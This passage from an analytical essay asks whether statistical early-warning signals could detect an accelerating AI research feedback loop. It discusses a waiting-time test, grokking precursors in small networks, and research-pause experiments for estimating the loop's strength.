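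Weekly readings would add little, because successive readings would be nearly identical. Estimating the recovery rate to within 50 percent takes about 32 recovery times, however often anyone takes a reading, because precision depends on how many times the system has had a chance to recover. With R at 0.5, that is 45 years at the faster pace. It would still be about seven years if the delay shrank to a week and research sped up by another factor of four.

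A false alarm would also be hard to recognize. A few lucky discoveries in a row could raise variance and correlation without any critical slowing down, as chance losses did in the populations that Boettiger and Hastings simulated. We can't learn the false-alarm rate from the history of AI because it is a single record with an unknown ending. Records of other technologies that never took off might provide a rough estimate.

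### The nearest published work

No published study appears to have applied variance or correlation to a record of AI progress. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a test based on waiting times. It adapts the feedback model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* so that ideas arrive at random moments and each one multiplies capability by a fixed factor. The average wait between ideas stays the same if progress is a steady exponential and gets shorter with each idea if progress is accelerating. In the accelerating case, if each idea doubles capability, the average wait shrinks by about 24 percent each time.

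Li and colleagues make assumptions that favor their hypothetical observer, who sees each idea arrive, knows the starting rate and how much each idea would speed up the next, and has to choose between the two patterns only once. The table shows how many ideas the observer must see to keep the chance of error at 5 percent, whichever pattern is real. In these examples capability initially doubles about every four and a half months.

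| Each idea multiplies capability by | Ideas needed | Average time to collect them | Average time left before the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Many small ideas give the observer more waiting times to compare, so the acceleration becomes clear sooner. Halving the speed-up from each idea raises the number of ideas needed to detect the acceleration by a factor of only about 1.6. An observer who didn't know the starting rate would probably also need about 1.6 times as many, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. They present the times as illustrations, not forecasts.

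Real observers would do worse, because nobody agrees on what counts as an idea. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and three were withdrawn a day later over a sign error. The test also looks for acceleration that began with the first idea, so it is closer to estimating R from a growing epidemic than to detecting a threshold in advance.

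### Abrupt changes inside one model

Researchers have found warning signals for a different event, a sudden change during the training of a single neural network. In "grokking", a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often abruptly, learns to handle new ones. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) studied small networks with up to about 1.5 million parameters. At intervals during training, Xu compared the result of updating the network on two batches of examples in one order with the result of using the opposite order. The difference rose sharply before grokking in all 15 successful runs on a task about nested brackets, and in 11 of 12 on a task of turning commands into actions. Suppressing the changes that produced the difference delayed or prevented grokking.

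*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses another internal measure to predict when grokking will happen and relates its results to critical slowing down. Its formula explains about half the variation in the time left before grokking.

Laboratories can repeat such training runs with different random starts and see exactly when the change happens. The AI research loop runs only once, across many successive systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "phase transition" broadly, for qualitative changes that need not be abrupt, and notes that an ability can emerge suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually. A sudden new ability would disturb the research loop, but its appearance would not show whether R was near 1.

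Critical slowing down might also describe how society responds to AI. The *Global Tipping Points* report (2023) suggests two ways to measure the resilience of social systems: how quickly they return after a known shock, and how their correlation changes over the long run. Researchers have tried such signals on economic crises, with mixed success, and on online debate. They could also track how quickly public trust in AI recovers after each accident. The method fits trust better than it fits the AI research loop, because trust has a natural range and may have a resting level, but the result would describe only public opinion.

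### Measuring one disturbance

A company could try to follow a single disturbance instead of waiting for statistics to accumulate. A computing shortage is a poor choice because it slows research for as long as it lasts, so it changes h as well as creating a shortfall. A leaked method helps rivals, and the original company's lead may disappear through copying, whatever R is. A pause in training is a better choice because the company knows exactly when it starts and ends.

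If a company whose algorithmic efficiency triples every year stops all research for a month while its supply of people and chips keeps growing, it falls about 9 percent behind its expected path. With h at 2.5 and a half-year delay, the shortfall shrinks at the same rate for the next six months whatever R is, because the lost gains would not have fed back yet. After a year, about 2.5 percent remains if R is 0.56 and 3.6 percent if it is 0.9, and after two years, 1.4 and 3.3 percent. To tell the two values of R apart at that point, when efficiency has grown ninefold, the company would have to know to within about a percentage point where it would have been without the pause.

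Repeated small experiments would be more precise. A company could give each new model to half of its teams a month early and track how long their advantage lasted. Teams share discoveries, so some of the advantage would spread to the others, but many comparisons would average out much of the noise. Yet a company that could do this well could also measure how much each gain contributes to later gains, which is much closer to measuring R itself. Burtsev recommends looking for a rise in how effectively each improvement helps produce the next.

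Laboratories would need better records to estimate R. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that real-time indicators of rapid gains are lacking, and recommends that laboratories track the experiments that AI agents run, the share of code that AI writes, its error rates and the kinds of problems that researchers delegate to it. These figures measure how much work AI does. Laboratories would also have to record when each improvement came into use and which later improvements depended on it.
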